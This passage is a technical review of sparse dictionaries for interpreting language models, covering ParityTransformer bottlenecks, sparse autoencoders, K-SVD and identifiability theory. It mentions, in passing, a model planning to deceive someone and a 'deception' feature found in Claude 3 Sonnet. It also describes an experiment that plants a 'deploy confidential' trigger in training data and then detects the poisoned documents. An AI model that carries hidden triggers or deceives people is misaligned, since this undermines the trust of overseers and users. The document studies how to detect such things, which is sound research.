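Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, came closer by putting a sparse bottleneck inside the network. They fine-tuned existing transformers so that, at chosen places, the network replaces its activation with the unweighted sum of the k code vectors that have the highest cosine similarity to it. Training adjusts the code vectors, so this is still a learned dictionary. In one experiment they trained a small transformer on the output of a machine with 100 states. Each MLP layer had only 128 neurons, but separate codes came to represent individual states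 and hundreds of combinations of a state and a digit. The codes identified states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons. Swapping in another state's codes made the network predict as if the machine were in that state.

The bottleneck made the model worse at predicting real text. Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 410 million parameters on Wikipedia articles and measured its loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. (Lower is better, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat.) Limiting each attention head to eight codes raised the loss from 2.41 to 2.74, about the level of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. With 64 codes per head, the loss was 2.55.

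### Inside the ParityTransformer

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. In every layer, an attention block moves information between tokens and an MLP processes each token separately, and both add their results to the residual stream. Mack and colleagues put their bottleneck directly before the MLP. In the smaller of their two-level models, which has 1,024 dimensions, the bottleneck works as follows.

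1. The layer scales the residual vector to a standard size.
2. It scores the 1,024 coordinate axes, which serve as the first level of features, and keeps 16 of them.
3. For each of those 16 parents, it scores 256 of the 32,768 codewords on the second level, 4,096 in all, and keeps 32.
4. It adds up the 48 chosen vectors, weighted by their strengths, and rescales the sum to the length of the original vector.
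5. The MLP receives this sum in place of the residual vector.

The larger model has 2,048 dimensions and 24 layers instead of 12, but the same number of codewords and active features. A three-level variant of the small model adds another 131,072 codewords with 64 active, for a total of 112 active features.

Searching level by level reduces the number of vectors the small model scores per token from 33,792 to 5,120. Mack and colleagues compare this to a mixture of experts, a kind of network that sends each input to a few of its many subnetworks. But the search never considers a codeword that fits the activation well if none of its parents is active. A strict tree would give each of the 1,024 parents only 32 codewords, so parents share children, and the search can reach a codeword through more than one parent.

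The fixed code saves memory. In the larger model, a learned dictionary of 32,768 vectors in each layer, with an encoder of the same size, would add 3.2 billion parameters to the original 1.3 billion. The chip would also have to keep fetching these parameters from its main memory, which is slow. The ParityTransformer computes each codeword from its index as needed, so the chip only has to hold the small generator matrix. For each coordinate, it counts the places where that coordinate's row of the matrix and the index both have a 1. The coordinate is positive if the count is even and negative if it is odd. For example, in the eight-element field from the previous section, the row for coordinate z + 1 is 110011. This row and the index 010110 both have a 1 in two places, so the coordinate is +1/√8.

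The models use only a small part of the code. Their 32,768 codewords are one thirty-second of those available in 1,024 dimensions.

Wide dictionaries often contain dead features, which never become active. This is a particular risk when the directions can't move toward the data, because a codeword whose scores are always small would never be picked. The ParityTransformer therefore measures scores in standard deviations from their mean before it picks the largest. It also uses these standardised scores as the strengths in the sum. Otherwise a feature could be picked for its high standardised score and then contribute almost nothing because its raw score was tiny. Training adjusts only one number per feature in the bottleneck, an offset. The model card (the documentation published with a model's weights) for *cayley-small-2L-mlp_in-20B*, the small two-level model, lists no dead features on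 either level at any point in training.

Because the MLP receives only the weighted sum, it can't act on anything the 48 active features leave out. This is the main advantage over an SAE, whose reconstruction always leaves an error that the original network may be using. Researchers also don't have to solve for the sparse code afterwards, because the bottleneck has already computed it. Whether the MLP can reliably separate 48 overlapping codewords still depends on the code's recovery guarantees.

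The guarantee has limits. The attention blocks read the residual stream directly, so information can travel between tokens without passing through any codeword. In initial experiments, Mack and colleagues also tried the bottleneck in front of attention, which gave a similar loss but noticeably worse interpretability. The design also doesn't force the network to use one codeword per concept. The network could spread a concept over several codewords or use one codeword for several concepts. It does the latter to some extent, because strengths can be negative. According to the model card for *cayley-large-2L-mlp_in-20B*, the larger model, positive and negative activations of the same feature have unrelated meanings, and most of the analysis tools count them as two features.

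### What the bottleneck costs

Mack and colleagues trained ParityTransformers with about 203 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of educational web text. A dense baseline, the same transformer without the bottleneck, reached about the same loss after 2.13 billion tokens at the small size and 3 billion at the large size, so the ParityTransformers used 9.4 and 6.7 times as many. They also took 1.2 to 2.1 times as long to process each token. Together, these differences mean that the two-level models took about 14 times as long to train as the baseline at the small size and 8 times as long at the large size.

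ParityTransformers and dense models with similar losses are about equally capable. On HellaSwag, a test of picking the right continuation of a short passage from four options, the larger ParityTransformer scores 38.5% and a dense baseline with nearly the same loss scores 37.9%. Mack and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck "imposes no obvious ceiling in capabilities".

That conclusion is hard to draw from models matched on loss, because the matching removes the difference in question. One co-author has also posted dense models trained on the full 20 billion tokens, *vanilla-small-20B* and *vanilla-large-20B*, which allow a comparison using the same amount of training data.

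| ParityTransformer | Its loss | Dense loss after 20B tokens | Gap in nats | Tokens the dense run needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, two levels | 3.167 | 2.853 | 0.314 | 2.65B |
| Small, three levels | 3.143 | 2.853 | 0.289 | 3.18B |
| Large, two levels | 2.796 | 2.542 | 0.254 | 5.42B |

A gap of 0.254 nats means the ParityTransformer gives the correct next token a probability about 22% lower, as a geometric average. For the small two-level model, the probability is 27% lower.

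The last column implies a ratio of only 3.7 for the large model, compared with 6.7 in the paper. The ratios differ because of the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. Lowering it toward the end of a run reduces the loss quickly. The paper's baseline had a budget of 3 billion tokens, and its learning rate was already falling when it reached the target loss. The 20-billion-token run passed the same loss at full learning rate. The 6.7 ratio is the better guide for anyone who wants an equally good dense model with as little compute as possible.

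The small model may have been close to the limit of what it could learn. An earlier version reached a loss of 3.173 after 10.5 billion tokens, and the final version reached 3.158 after 20 billion, measured the same way during training. Nearly doubling the data lowered the loss by only 0.015 nats, though this is only suggestive because the two versions had somewhat different training recipes. The smaller gap at 1.3 billion parameters is encouraging, but that model saw about 15 tokens per parameter, compared with 99 for the small one. The gap may have shrunk because the larger model still had more left to learn.

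Learned bottlenecks would be slower still. In tests by Mack and colleagues, transformers with an ordinary TopK dictionary in every layer took 3.2 to 16 times as long per token as the dense baseline, and the largest didn't fit in memory. But TopK searches the whole dictionary for every token, so these models differ from the fixed-code ones in both dictionary and search method. A learned dictionary with a hierarchical search would also save some of that time, but not the memory.

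Another way to make a network interpretable by design is to restrict its weights instead of its activations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They find that sparser weights make circuits easier to understand but the model less capable, and that scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is difficult. Mack and colleagues' models are much larger but don't produce circuits with so few connections.

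### How its features compare with those of an SAE

For most of the interpretability tests, Mack and colleagues compared a 1.3-billion-parameter ParityTransformer with SAEs trained on the dense baseline that had seen 3 billion tokens. This ParityTransformer is a different model from the one in the cost comparison above. It was trained with two extra loss terms, for reconstruction and variance, and its language loss is slightly worse, 0.289 nats behind the dense model at equal data.

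The SAEBench evaluation used two kinds of SAE, TopK and Matryoshka. A Matryoshka SAE learns a nested dictionary, in which a small group of entries has to reconstruct the activation reasonably well without the rest, so that general entries continue to represent general features. The scores at layer 12 are below.

| Test | ParityTransformer | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (higher is better) | 0.802 | 0.786 | 0.769 |
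| Automated interpretability (higher is better) | 0.796 | 0.859 | 0.891 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.01 | 0.807 | 0.180 |
| Two concept-removal tests (higher is better) | 0.060 and 0.001 | 0.175 and 0.080 | 0.398 and 0.275 |

The ParityTransformer's lead on sparse probing is small and comes from one layer of one model. Mack and colleagues themselves cite Korznikov and colleagues' finding that random baselines match trained SAEs on this test, so the lead is weak evidence. The fixed code does clearly worse on automated interpretability, meaning that a language model's descriptions of the code's features predict their activity less well.

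In the concept-removal tests, researchers switch off the entries tied to one concept and check whether classifiers lose that concept and keep others. The ParityTransformer scores close to zero on both tests. Mack and colleagues include these results for completeness, because SAEBench advises against using the tests on models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, where noise obscures the signal. But the Matryoshka SAE beats the TopK SAE on both tests, as Karvonen and colleagues also found with other models. The tests therefore seem to detect some signal at this size, and the ParityTransformer's low scores need an explanation.

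The results of direct interventions look better for the ParityTransformer. Mack and colleagues used three tasks for which earlier work had traced how language models arrive at their answers. In one, the model is given "The nurse said that" and predicts "she". The researchers then edit a few features to bring the activation closer to one from a sentence about, for example, a doctor, and check whether "he" becomes more likely. The other tasks involve picking the right name in a sentence about giving and continuing a range of years with a later year. The ParityTransformer needed fewer edits on all three tasks than the four kinds of SAE tested, which included TopK and Matryoshka.

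However, an edit differs between the two models. One edit in the ParityTransformer can replace an active feature with a different one, which takes two edits in an SAE because each edit changes the strength of a single entry. Since the tests allowed only one, two or four edits, this could explain much of the difference.

The choice of layers may also have hurt the SAEs. For the pronoun and year tasks, Mack and colleagues edited the dense model at layer 1, where changing the MLP's output at all tokens had the largest effect. But they edited only the last token, and by layer 1 little information about the nurse may have reached the word "that". For the same tasks, they edited the ParityTransformer at layers 6 and 10. In the task about names, they edited both models at layer 11, and the ParityTransformer's advantage was smaller. Mack and colleagues attribute this to the large role of attention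 in that task, but using the same layer for both models could also explain it.

To test steering, Mack and colleagues strengthened features related to each of 100 simple concepts, such as religion or space, while the models wrote. They steered the ParityTransformer at every layer and the dense model at only one, because each worked best that way. A language model then rated how much of the concept appeared in the text, from 0 to 2. The ParityTransformer's best average was about 0.23 and the dense model's about 0.18. Both are weak, since a score of 0.5 meant "very subtle hints". The ParityTransformer's text also stayed fluent as the steering got stronger, which was the clearer benefit. Mack and colleagues suggest that the bottlenecks in later layers discard the parts of the change that don't fit a normal activation.

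Only one experiment compares fixed and learned dictionaries on the same network. Mack and colleagues planted the word "confidential" after "deploy" in 1,024 places in the training text and fine-tuned small ParityTransformers on it. They used the models' built-in features to search for 100 of the altered documents among 12,800 clean ones. For comparison, they trained SAEs with 32,768 entries on the same fine-tuned network. The built-in features did about as well as the SAEs, and especially well in later layers, so learning a second dictionary added little. Most of the documents that either method retrieved were clean, however. The same models would also make a good test of feature recovery, because the codewords in the bottleneck are known and one could count how many an SAE finds.

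### Whether another dictionary would have done as well

The hypothesis covers any nearly orthogonal set of directions, but all the ParityTransformers use the same code. Mack and colleagues report no model with random directions in its place. They built a version with a learned dictionary but report only its speed, not its loss or interpretability scores. Their results therefore don't show whether the choice of directions is unimportant or this code is unusually good or bad.

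A random codebook would be an inexpensive control. A table of 32,768 random sign vectors in 1,024 dimensions takes about four megabytes, and all 12 layers could share it. Mack and colleagues estimate that training one small ParityTransformer costs about $128. If random signs gave the same loss and the same interpretability, that would be good evidence for their view and would mean that the algebra matters only for speed and memory. Korznikov and colleagues used random dictionaries to read networks that had finished training, so their experiments don't show whether random signs would work as well during training.

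Using a learned dictionary in the same place would instead test whether letting the directions adapt improves the loss or the features. A fair comparison would need the same hierarchy, because the hierarchy probably explains much of the near-zero absorption.

Training an ordinary SAE encourages absorption. If the entry for the word "short" also encodes the fact that the word starts with S, the general S entry can stay inactive, which makes the code sparser without reducing accuracy. The ParityTransformer removes most of this incentive with two rules, neither of which depends on the Kloosterman code. Each level has its own quota, so turning off a first-level feature only makes room for another first-level feature. A second-level codeword also can't be active unless at least one of its parents is.

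Matryoshka SAEs show that a learned dictionary can benefit greatly from a hierarchy. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* reports far less absorption than in standard SAEs, and in Mack and colleagues' comparison the absorption score falls from 0.807 to 0.180. The nesting makes general entries more likely to stay active but doesn't guarantee it, which could explain why some absorption remains.

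The fixed code may still contribute to the low absorption score. A learned vector for "short" can tilt toward the direction for words starting with S, whereas a codeword's overlap with every first-level axis always has magnitude 1/√d, or about 0.02 in the larger model. But the MLP can learn to respond to the codeword for "short" as it would to a general feature for words starting with S, even when no such feature is active. A test for absorption in the dictionary vectors would miss this, so the low score doesn't show that the network itself keeps general and specific features separate.

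The benefit of a deeper hierarchy is also uncertain. The three-level small model's loss is 0.025 nats lower than the two-level model's, but it has 112 active features instead of 48, and that looser bottleneck alone could produce the gain.

All of this concerns small models trained from scratch. The MLPs of an already trained network have learned to use the whole residual vector, but fine-tuning might move such a network into a fixed code without starting over. Tamkin and colleagues did this with learned code vectors and kept most of the network's performance, but only because the network's weights could change. When they froze the weights in preliminary experiments and trained only the code vectors to reconstruct the activations, performance was significantly worse. With a fixed codebook and frozen weights, the code vectors couldn't adapt either.

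## The case for learning the dictionary from the network's activations

Training moves a network's feature directions wherever that lowers the loss, without using any formula from coding theory. If we rotate the activation space at one layer and adjust the weights on either side to compensate, the network produces the same outputs as before, apart from complications such as normalisation steps that treat each coordinate separately, but its features now point in different directions. A dictionary learned from the new activations can capture these directions, whereas a fixed codebook generally wouldn't fit them, even if it happened to fit the original ones. Information about the directions therefore has to come from the network itself, and its activations are the most direct source.

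This argument assumes that the activations contain enough information to identify the directions. Under idealised conditions, they do.

### When the activations determine the dictionary

Suppose every activation can be written in only one way as an exact weighted sum of at most k of the N dictionary vectors. Suppose also that every combination of k features appears often enough, with varied strengths. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved that any dictionary of N vectors that rebuilds all these activations from at most k vectors each must then contain the same vectors, though their order, lengths and signs may differ. These differences are harmless, since doubling a vector and halving its strength leaves the activation unchanged.

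The proof is easiest to follow for k = 1, where each activation is a multiple of a single feature direction. A rival dictionary that rebuilds each activation from one vector must therefore contain every feature direction. There are N directions and the rival has N vectors, so each of its vectors must lie along one of those directions.

For k = 2, the activations in which only features 1 and 2 are active lie in a plane. The rival has finitely many pairs of vectors, so once there are more of these activations than pairs, at least two of them must use the same pair. Those two activations point in different directions, so the rival's pair must span the same plane. The same reasoning applies to features 1 and 3, whose plane meets the plane of features 1 and 2 only along the direction of feature 1. Hillar and Sommer complete the proof by showing that the rival must have a vector along every such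 line. For larger k, the planes become k-dimensional subspaces.

The theorem assumes far more data than anyone could collect. Even a version with randomly drawn strengths uses k + 1 activations for every possible combination of k features, which is about 10⁵³ activations for 3,200 features with 20 active. This amount is sufficient but not necessary. For dictionaries with no more vectors than dimensions, *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) cites results that need only on the order of N log N samples for N vectors, or tens of thousands for 3,200 vectors.

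Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, relax the conditions in ways that matter for real networks. They allow noise and show that the error in the recovered directions grows only in proportion to it. They also need far fewer combinations of features, as long as the combinations containing a given feature have only that feature in common and every feature appears in the same number of combinations. For example, if nine features are arranged in a 3 × 3 grid and only whole rows and whole columns can be active together, each feature belongs to one row and one column, which share no other feature. Six combinations are then enough, instead of all 84 possible combinations of three.

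Nobody knows the true N for a real network, but Garfinkle and Hillar also address this problem. In the grid example, a researcher who trains ten vectors instead of nine is still guaranteed to recover at least eight of the features.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) compares dictionaries of different sizes, again assuming that every combination of k features occurs with varied strengths. No dictionary with reasonably well-separated vectors can rebuild every activation from fewer than k of them, and any such dictionary with fewer than N vectors needs at least 2k for some activations. The paper's example is a language with a single word for a tree beside a sidewalk. That word shortens the description when both are present, but describing a tree alone takes two words, one of which has to mean "no sidewalk".

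### Features that occur together

Real features often violate these conditions. Suppose a network has a general feature for dogs, with direction f₁, and a specific one for border collies, with direction f₂. Whenever the border collie feature is active, so is the dog feature. Every combination of active features that includes border collies also includes dogs, so the subspaces in the proof meet in the plane spanned by f₁ and f₂, which isn't enough to identify f₂.

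Peng and colleagues write the ambiguity as an identity. For any number λ,

a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ = (a₁ + λa₂)f₁ + a₂(f₂ − λf₁).

Both sides use two vectors and give the same activation. If f₁ and f₂ are perpendicular and λ = 1, the vector for border collies on the right is 45° away from the true one. More data doesn't help, because the identity holds for every activation. But Peng and colleagues point out that for λ ≥ 0 each entry is still active on the same inputs as before. A researcher would correctly learn when the network detects a border collie, but not the direction in which it stores that fact.

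Negative values of λ are worse. With λ = −1, the vector for border collies becomes f₂ + f₁, and the strength of the dog entry falls to a₁ − a₂. If a₁ = a₂, the dog entry switches off for border collies, which is the feature absorption described earlier. Even perfect optimisation for sparsity will produce this wrong dictionary.

### Fixed and learned dictionaries for images

Image processing researchers weighed fixed dictionaries against learned ones two decades ago. *Dictionaries for Sparse Representation Modeling* (Rubinstein, Bruckstein and Elad) describes one way to choose a dictionary, which is to build it from a mathematical model of the data. Cosine waves and wavelets are the classic examples. *K-SVD* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) introduced the leading method for learning a dictionary instead.

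K-SVD alternates between two steps. It first finds a sparse code for each example while holding the dictionary fixed. It then updates the dictionary one vector at a time. For each vector, it takes the examples that use it, subtracts the other vectors' contributions, and replaces the vector and its strengths in those examples with the best single-vector fit to what remains.

Aharon and colleagues trained a dictionary of 441 vectors on 11,000 patches of 8 × 8 pixels from photographs of faces. They compared it with cosine and Haar wavelet dictionaries of the same size on a face that was not in the training data. At less than 1.5 bits per pixel, the learned dictionary compressed the image up to 1 to 2 decibels better, which corresponds to 21% to 37% less squared error for the same file size. It also filled in missing pixels more accurately.

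The gap was smaller in Elad and Aharon (2006), *Image Denoising via Sparse and Redundant Representations*, which tested how well dictionaries of 256 vectors removed noise from standard images. The averages below exclude the highest noise levels.

| Method | Average quality (dB, higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Fixed cosine dictionary | 34.45 |
| K-SVD dictionary trained on 100,000 patches from other photographs | about the same |
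| Wavelet method of Portilla and colleagues | 34.62 |
| K-SVD dictionary trained on the noisy image itself | 34.86 |

A dictionary learned from images in general did no better than cosines, but one learned from the particular image reduced the squared error by about 9%. The benefit was clearest in an image with a lot of fine texture. At high noise levels, however, this approach deteriorated faster than the wavelet method.

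An SAE is closer to the dictionary trained on the image, because its training data come from the network it is meant to explain. The fixed dictionaries in these tests also had an advantage over an algebraic codebook, since cosines suit the way brightness usually changes smoothly from one pixel to the next in photographs, while the Kloosterman code is not based on any assumption about how a network arranges its features. Still, these experiments measured reconstruction, not feature recovery, and a well-chosen fixed dictionary lost by only a few tenths of a decibel at denoising.

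### What learned dictionaries have found in large models

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration on a large language model in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet.

| Dictionary size | Entries that never fired in 10 million tokens | Entries that did |
|---|---|---|
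| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance. Templeton and colleagues found entries for many concepts, including the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, transit infrastructure, security flaws in code, sarcasm and deception. Many entries responded to the same concept in several languages. Some also responded to pictures of the concept, although the SAEs had been trained only on text. Changing an entry's strength while the model generated text changed the output in a way that fit the entry's description.

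Researchers did not specify which concepts the SAEs should find, and entries learned from text that also respond to the same concepts in images are unlikely to be quirks of the training text. But Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their set of features is incomplete and that they have no rigorous way to check whether it captures the model's computations. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from the deception feature, since a model can represent lying without lying. Interpretable entries also don't prove that learning the directions was necessary, since Korznikov and colleagues' frozen random dictionaries scored well on standard tests too.

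K-SVD, an older method, can also learn dictionaries at the scale where SAEs are used. The team that introduced SAEs for language models in 2023 avoided methods like K-SVD partly because they seemed too slow. The team also worried that a more powerful method might recover features that the network can't access. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab have since made K-SVD about 10,000 times faster, cutting an estimated 30 days of computing to eight minutes. On SAEBench, its dictionaries scored about as well as SAEs on all six metrics. The researchers suggest that both methods may be close to the best possible result. The frozen-dictionary results suggest another possible explanation, that good and mediocre dictionaries get similar scores on the benchmark.

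### Tests with known features

Synthetic data avoid this problem. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and generated activations with an average of 20 active features. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active entries, which no one could do for a real network.

Korznikov and colleagues first made all the features equally frequent. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, using far fewer than 10⁵³ samples. The Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK lets the number of active entries vary between activations, and JumpReLU uses learned thresholds. Only three of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine above 0.8 with any BatchTopK dictionary vector. The researchers think TopK did better because its strict limit on active entries leaves less room for alternative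 solutions.

They then made some features much rarer than others, as in real language data, with frequencies from about one activation in 16 to one in 300,000. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so that score did not reflect the difference in recovery.

The features they did recover were almost all among the most frequent. Given how the frequencies were drawn, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. TopK's result is therefore better than it sounds for describing typical activations, but it is little help in finding a rare feature, such as one active only when a model is planning to deceive someone.

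The test may also be harder than reading features from a real network. With 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, interference on a projection is typically about 0.45 times the strength of one feature. With 160 active directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, it would be about 0.26 times. But the synthetic features were independent, which made the problem easier than it is in a language model.

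One problem is that dictionary training can get stuck. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with two perpendicular features and two dictionary entries. One entry responds to both features and outputs their average, while the other is dead. Small adjustments to the encoder alone or the decoder alone can't reduce the error, and the dead entry receives no training signal. Tang and colleagues prove that such traps are common under a simplified loss in which features appear one at a time.

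A common remedy is to restart dead entries so that they point toward activations the SAE rebuilds badly. When Tang and colleagues did this while training an SAE with 131,072 entries on Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B, the final loss was lower.

Tang and colleagues also show that an SAE can reach zero loss without finding any true feature, as the rotated triangle did in the first section. They propose feature anchoring, which pulls some dictionary entries toward directions the researcher already knows. In a synthetic test with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, a TopK SAE recovered 84.9% of the features that weren't used as anchors, and anchoring raised this to 87.6%. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none at the required cosine of 0.95, with or without anchors.

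Anchoring fixes part of the dictionary in advance, but it uses information about the features to do so. In the synthetic test, the anchors were true feature directions. For a real image model, they were average activations for labelled categories, such as dog breeds. A codeword chosen by a formula would not provide this information.

### Different runs, different features

On a real language model, researchers can at least check whether two training runs agree. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For SAEs with about 131,000 entries on one layer of Llama 3 8B, the runs shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose found similar disagreement in three language models and with several types of SAE. TopK SAEs were less consistent than ReLU SAEs, which is surprising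 given how well TopK did on synthetic data.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to break down activations, not a complete list of the features the network uses. This weakens the case for learning the dictionary, because if the directions depend partly on the random seed, the activations alone didn't determine them.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues show in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) that the disagreement matters less than one would expect from the 30% figure. They estimated the chance that an entry similar to each one would appear in another run. The stable entries accounted for most of the dictionary's ability to rebuild activations and preserve the model's predictions. Removing an unstable entry made little difference, and most unstable entries responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

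Gerasimov and colleagues also found that different runs often find the same small subspace but divide it into different directions. They reproduced this in synthetic experiments by confining several true features to a few dimensions. Each run found the right subspace but not the individual features. The example of dogs and border collies above has the same problem, because the activations determine the plane of the two features but not both directions within it.

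*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* tries to make the runs agree. It proves that two SAEs will learn nearly the same dictionary and assign nearly the same codes if they meet several conditions. Both must reconstruct every activation accurately. Their dictionaries must also roughly preserve the lengths of the sparse combinations that occur in the data. This is a weaker form of the restricted isometry property from compressed sensing. Finally, the features must occur in varied enough combinations that no two always appear together.

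The paper makes three changes to a TopK SAE. It allows negative strengths, adds a penalty on overlap between vectors that are likely to be active together, and replaces the single-pass encoder with one that refines its output over five steps. The table compares pairs of runs, each with a dictionary of 4,096 entries in 768 dimensions. Dictionary similarity is the average cosine between matched vectors, and code overlap is the number of entries active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

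| SAE | Dictionary similarity, synthetic | Code overlap, synthetic | Dictionary similarity, Pythia-160M | Code overlap, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative strengths | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With overlap penalty added | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With five-step encoder added | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On synthetic data, the full method is almost perfectly consistent. Some of the improvement comes from how the data were made, because the true strengths could be negative and an ordinary TopK SAE would need two opposite vectors for each feature. But the better encoder alone raised code overlap from 0.49 to 1.00, so the amortisation gap had been a large part of the problem.

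On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the five-step encoder rebuilt the activations most accurately but gave the least consistent results. The paper attributes the inconsistency to the difficulty of training this encoder. Alternatively, real activations may not be exact sparse sums of well-mixed features, in which case a more flexible encoder would find more dictionaries that fit equally well. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

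Consistency is also only a minimum requirement. A fixed codebook would score perfectly on dictionary similarity because its vectors never change, whether or not they match anything in the network.

### Whether larger dictionaries settle down

Features also change when the dictionary grows. In feature splitting, a general entry in a small SAE becomes several more specific entries in a larger one. If entries kept splitting indefinitely, there would be no true dictionary to find.

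Peng and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) too small to hold every feature still recovers the most common ones, and that larger SAEs recover more of them. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls off as 1/i², a dictionary of m vectors is certain to recover only on the order of √m features, although SAEs recovered many more in simulations. But the theory makes predictions that Peng and colleagues could test on two large embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector.

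The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 entries. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 entries had a close match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions of greatest variance, the figure was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

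These numbers look much better than the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found with the same cosine threshold, but the dictionaries differed in size. A dictionary of 4,096 entries contains mostly common features, while one of 131,000 has a long tail of rare ones, which tend to vary between runs. The two results are compatible if SAEs find common features reliably and rare ones unreliably, as they did in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test.

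Peng and colleagues also followed the feature for words beginning with "a". In the SAE with 512 entries, one entry detected between 88% and 100% of the words beginning with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". In the SAE with 2,048 entries, the corresponding entry still detected every "ah" word, but only 24% of "ab" words, 34% of "ap" words and 39% of "as" words. Separate entries detected the rest. The vectors of these separate entries were mixtures of the specific direction and the general one, as the identity with negative λ predicts. The general entry recovered in still larger SAEs.

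The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active entries as the largest ones. Splitting and absorption may therefore come largely from setting k too low. A researcher can correct that, but for a real network, nobody knows the right k in advance.

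## The case for fixing the structure and learning the values

A designer can also fix part of a dictionary with a formula or a random draw and train the rest to fit the network. The fixed part saves memory and can make guarantees possible. Researchers have made this split in at least three ways.

| Design | Fixed in advance | Learned from data |
|---|---|---|
| Expander SAE | Which few coordinates each dictionary vector may use | The values at those coordinates |
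| Double sparsity | A base dictionary | Which few base vectors make up each dictionary vector, and their weights |
| Hyperdimensional probe | Every codeword and the concept it stands for | A map from activations to codewords |

Expander SAEs and double sparsity fit the directions to the data. The hyperdimensional probe keeps its codewords fixed and uses a separate trained network to map activations to them.

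### Expander SAEs and their guarantee

Mendoza-Smith starts from a TopK SAE with N dictionary vectors in d dimensions. Before training, a random mask selects s coordinates of each vector, and the others stay at zero. Training adjusts only the values at the selected coordinates, so the dictionary has sN learned numbers instead of dN. The encoder reuses the same numbers. An 8-byte seed is enough to regenerate the mask.

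A mask defines a graph with a line from each dictionary vector to each coordinate it may use. In a good mask, this graph is an expander, meaning that every small group of vectors reaches nearly as many coordinates as it would if no two vectors shared any. If each vector may use s coordinates, every group of j vectors, up to some maximum size, must reach at least (1 − ε)sj coordinates. Here is a mask for six vectors in four dimensions, with s = 2.

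| | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | f₄ | f₅ | f₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 | ● | ● | ● | | | |
| Coordinate 2 | ● | | | ● | ● | |
| Coordinate 3 | | ● | | ● | | ● |
| Coordinate 4 | | | ● | | ● | ● |

Any two vectors have four dots between them and reach at least three coordinates, so ε = ¼ for groups of up to two. Four vectors have eight dots but can reach only four coordinates, so ε rises to ½ for groups of up to four.

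The learned values matter too. Mendoza-Smith measures how evenly a vector spreads its weight by the flatness factor

β = √s × (the largest absolute value in any dictionary vector).

It equals 1 when all s values have the same size and √s when some vector puts all its weight on one coordinate. The theorem states that if the mask expands for groups of up to 2k vectors and

2β²ε < 1,

then no activation can be an exact sum of k or fewer dictionary vectors in two different ways.

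For the proof, suppose two such codes gave the same activation. Their difference u would have at most 2k nonzero strengths, and the dictionary would turn it into the zero vector. Go through the vectors in u from the strongest to the weakest, and count a collision whenever one uses a coordinate that an earlier one has already used. Expansion allows at most εsr collisions among the first r vectors, for every r, so the collisions can't pile up on the strongest ones. Each collision involves a value of at most β/√s, while the absolute values in each vector add up to at least √s/β. Even if every collision cancels as much as it can,

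‖Du‖₁ ≥ √s(1/β − 2βε)‖u‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The right side is positive unless u is zero, so the two codes must be the same.

The small mask shows both ways the condition can fail. With one active vector, the condition is β² < 2. At β² = 2, f₁ and f₂ could both put all their weight on coordinate 1 and become the same vector. With two active vectors, the condition fails even when the values are perfectly flat. If every dot is +1/√2, then f₁ + f₆, f₂ + f₅ and f₃ + f₄ all give the same activation.

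Unlike a codebook's coherence, this guarantee depends on values learned in training, so we can't know in advance that it will hold. It is also far from holding in practice. Mendoza-Smith estimated ε and β for dictionaries trained on Pythia-70M, and the condition failed in every tested setting. In some of these settings, no mask could have satisfied it. For example, with k = 64 and s = 50, a group of 128 vectors has 6,400 nonzero positions but only 512 coordinates, so ε is at least 0.92.

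A stricter condition, β²ε(2k + 1) < 1, guarantees that orthogonal matching pursuit finds the right vectors. This method adds one dictionary vector at a time, choosing the one that best matches what is still unexplained and then refitting all the strengths. If two vectors share even one coordinate, ε is at least 1/(2s), so the condition requires s to exceed k. Mendoza-Smith presents both results as motivation for the design and does not claim that they certify the trained dictionaries.

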